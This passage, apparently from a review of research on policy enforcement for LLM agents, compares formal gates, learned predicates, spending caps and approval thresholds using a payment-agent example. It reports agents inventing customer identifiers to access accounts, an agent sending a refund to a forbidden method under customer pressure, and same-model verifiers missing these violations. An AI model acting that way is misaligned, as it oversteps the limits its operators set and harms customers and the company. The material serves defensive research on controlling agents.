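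Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks, including judging whether a support agent had passed a customer to a human exactly when the rules required it. On three tasks, programs that used GPT-5.4 nano to answer the predicates were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% when the same model judged each case directly from the policy. On the fourth task, which was scored by the overlap between sets of answers, the program scored 0.78 and the direct method 0.38. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort and no program did better on all four tasks than GPT-5.4 nano with a program.

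The programs give more consistent answers. On the fourth task, two open-weight models that ran the programs changed their answers on 5% to 7% of inputs across five runs, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 without a program. Consistency helps an auditor trace a decision to a particular predicate, but a program can give the same wrong answer every time.

SCOPE does not prove that its program matches the policy or that its predicates return correct answers. Mazza and Levi say they gave up formal guarantees to handle policies that no solver accepts, and they call verifying such programs an open problem. An error rate of 13% to 18% would also far exceed all the other terms in the payment agent's budget combined.

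If Dana replied "fine, once they've corrected the tax", LEANGUARD would wait until she confirmed the exact payment, provided it had the trusted confirmation screen that its design calls for. A SCOPE program would ask a small model what she meant and act on the answer. LEANGUARD's approach adds a step for Dana, while SCOPE's risks a wrong payment of 20,000. A company could use both, with a learned predicate sorting Dana's replies and a formal gate holding large payments until she confirms them. Palumbo and colleagues allow a more direct combination because their Datalog rules can call a classifier, but the guarantee for any rule that does so depends on the classifier.

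### What enforcement costs

Any gate can prevent all harmful actions by blocking every action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore reports the share of safe actions its gate lets through, along with the rates of harm and task success.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which Dantas and colleagues cite, suggests that enforcement greatly reduces an agent's usefulness. Enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly. The study used 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. With enforcement, the model planned an action, proposed it, and then judged the proposal against the company's policy, so the verifier was the same language model with a different prompt.

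| Model and domain | Tasks completed, without and with enforcement | Completed safely, without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was at most 2.6% even without enforcement, so enforcement did not cause the low rate. The models completed few tasks, and they nearly always broke a rule in the ones they completed.

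The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one conversation, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent accessed an account without identifying the customer. The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, where an audit found invented data in 93.7% of conversations. The verifier evidently let most of these cases through. It judged the text of each proposal and could not reliably tell where an identifier had come from.

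Rejections made only a small difference to success. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks in conversations with no rejections or technical errors, and 18.7% in conversations with rejections but no technical errors. The verifier had a clearer effect on computation, as agents with one used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results than *The Verifier Tax* on the same benchmark. Its system, Agent-C, makes the model replace forbidden calls. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and complies with the policy. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 75.2%, and the open model Qwen3-32B improved from 25.5% to 53.3% on retail tasks. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different models and rules.

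Sah and colleagues propose a stricter gate that rejects any identifier not found in an earlier tool result. Ordinary software can check this against the log without interpreting natural language.

### Rules about the log instead of the meaning

Agent-C enforces such a rule for refunds. The shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, with instructions to complain if the agent refused. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal. With enforcement, Agent-C blocked the refund after comparing the requested method with the one in the order record, a comparison whose result no wording could have changed.

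Such a rule can still fail to match the intent. Kamath and colleagues call their formula a faithful translation of the policy. As printed, though, it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and does not check that the card belongs to the customer. The shop's own software may make that check.

Palumbo and colleagues' policies can track how events in the log influence later ones. An event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on another tainted event. A rule against all tainted payments would stop the accounts department from paying anyone, because every payment depends on an invoice from outside. The company could instead forbid any tainted change to the account numbers in its ledger. The agent could then never update the ledger because of an email with new bank details, however convincing the email was, and an employee would have to make the change.

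### Making a misreading less harmful

Caps can be more specific than a weekly ceiling. In the attack tests, LEANGUARD's policies required a grant for each effect of a call, specifying the destination, a maximum amount and a period of validity. The policies also limited how many calls the agent could make. For the payment agent, a grant might allow up to 5,000 to be paid to Hartley's listed account before Friday.

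A cap on single payments does not limit the total paid. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that an institution may permit two steps separately but forbid them in combination. For example, a company may let an employee draft some payment instructions and approve others, but not draft and approve the same one. Limits therefore have to cover sequences of actions, as a cap on the total paid each week or to each supplier does.

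Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks a business trip is allowed to reserve a fare but not to buy it. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than 200. If nobody approves a more expensive fare, the agent releases the reservation. If a clerk caught 80% of the wrong payments during a two-day hold, the payment agent's 1.6% risk would fall to about 0.3%.

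The agent can also demand more certainty before it takes a more serious action. Armesto and Kolb express this as a condition on an action a:

P(a is authorised) ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) measures how severe the action is, and the required probability α never falls as severity rises. They do not say what α should be, and they have not tested the idea. The test for when to ask about an ambiguous instruction, q × L > c, supplies a simple choice. With q as the chance that the payment is wrong, the agent should act without asking only when

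P(a is authorised) ≥ 1 − c/L

If asking a question costs 5, the agent needs to be 97.5% certain to make a payment of 200 without asking, and 99.975% certain for a payment of 20,000. An agent with a 1.6% chance of error on each payment should therefore ask about any payment above roughly 310. The company's threshold of 5,000 makes sense only if the chance of losing the money is below 0.1%, or if the company expects to recover most of what it pays by mistake.

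These thresholds need trustworthy probabilities, which a language model may not provide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using strict rules to limit the worst damage and uncertainty estimates to trigger milder interventions. It found little research on combining the two. This approach suits the payment agent, since a poor estimate would make it ask too many or too few questions but could not raise the weekly ceiling.

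### If every document is misread

Suppose the agent misreads every invoice and email for a week. An employee has entered the permitted bank accounts by hand, Dana approves large payments by pressing a button in the accounting software, and no payment can bypass the gate.

| Property | Does it still hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20,000 leaves the company in the week | Yes | The gate adds up the amounts sent to the bank |
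| Money goes only to listed accounts | Yes | The gate compares account numbers |
| Every payment waits two days | Yes | The gate uses a clock |
| Dana confirmed the exact amount and account of every payment above 5,000 | Yes | The software stores both when she presses the button |
| The agent pays each record at most once | Yes | The gate logs a payment before sending it |
| The agent pays each invoice at most once | Not necessarily | Two misread copies of one bill can become two records |
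| Each payment matches its invoice | Not necessarily | The amount or supplier may be wrong |
| Dana has approved, if she answers by email | Not necessarily | The model may have misread her reply |
| The agent pays every bill due this week | Not necessarily | A due date or a whole bill may be missing |

For the first three properties, misreading and false documents drop out of the error budget. What remains is

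w + δ = 0.1001%

which is about one sixteenth of the original total. The list of accounts adds a term of its own, because an employee may have copied a number wrongly or believed a fraudster.

Dana's confirmation gives less protection than the table suggests. The gate can prove that she confirmed 20,000 to a particular account, but if the screen shows only the misread record, she may not realise that the invoice is for 2,000. Showing her the original invoice next to the record would let her catch the mistake, but she would have to read the invoice herself.

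Even if the whole 20,000 goes to the wrong suppliers on the list, the company knows all of them and can ask for the money back. Repairing relations with the suppliers it failed to pay may be harder. The five properties that survive misreading don't protect those suppliers, because an agent that paid nobody would satisfy all five.
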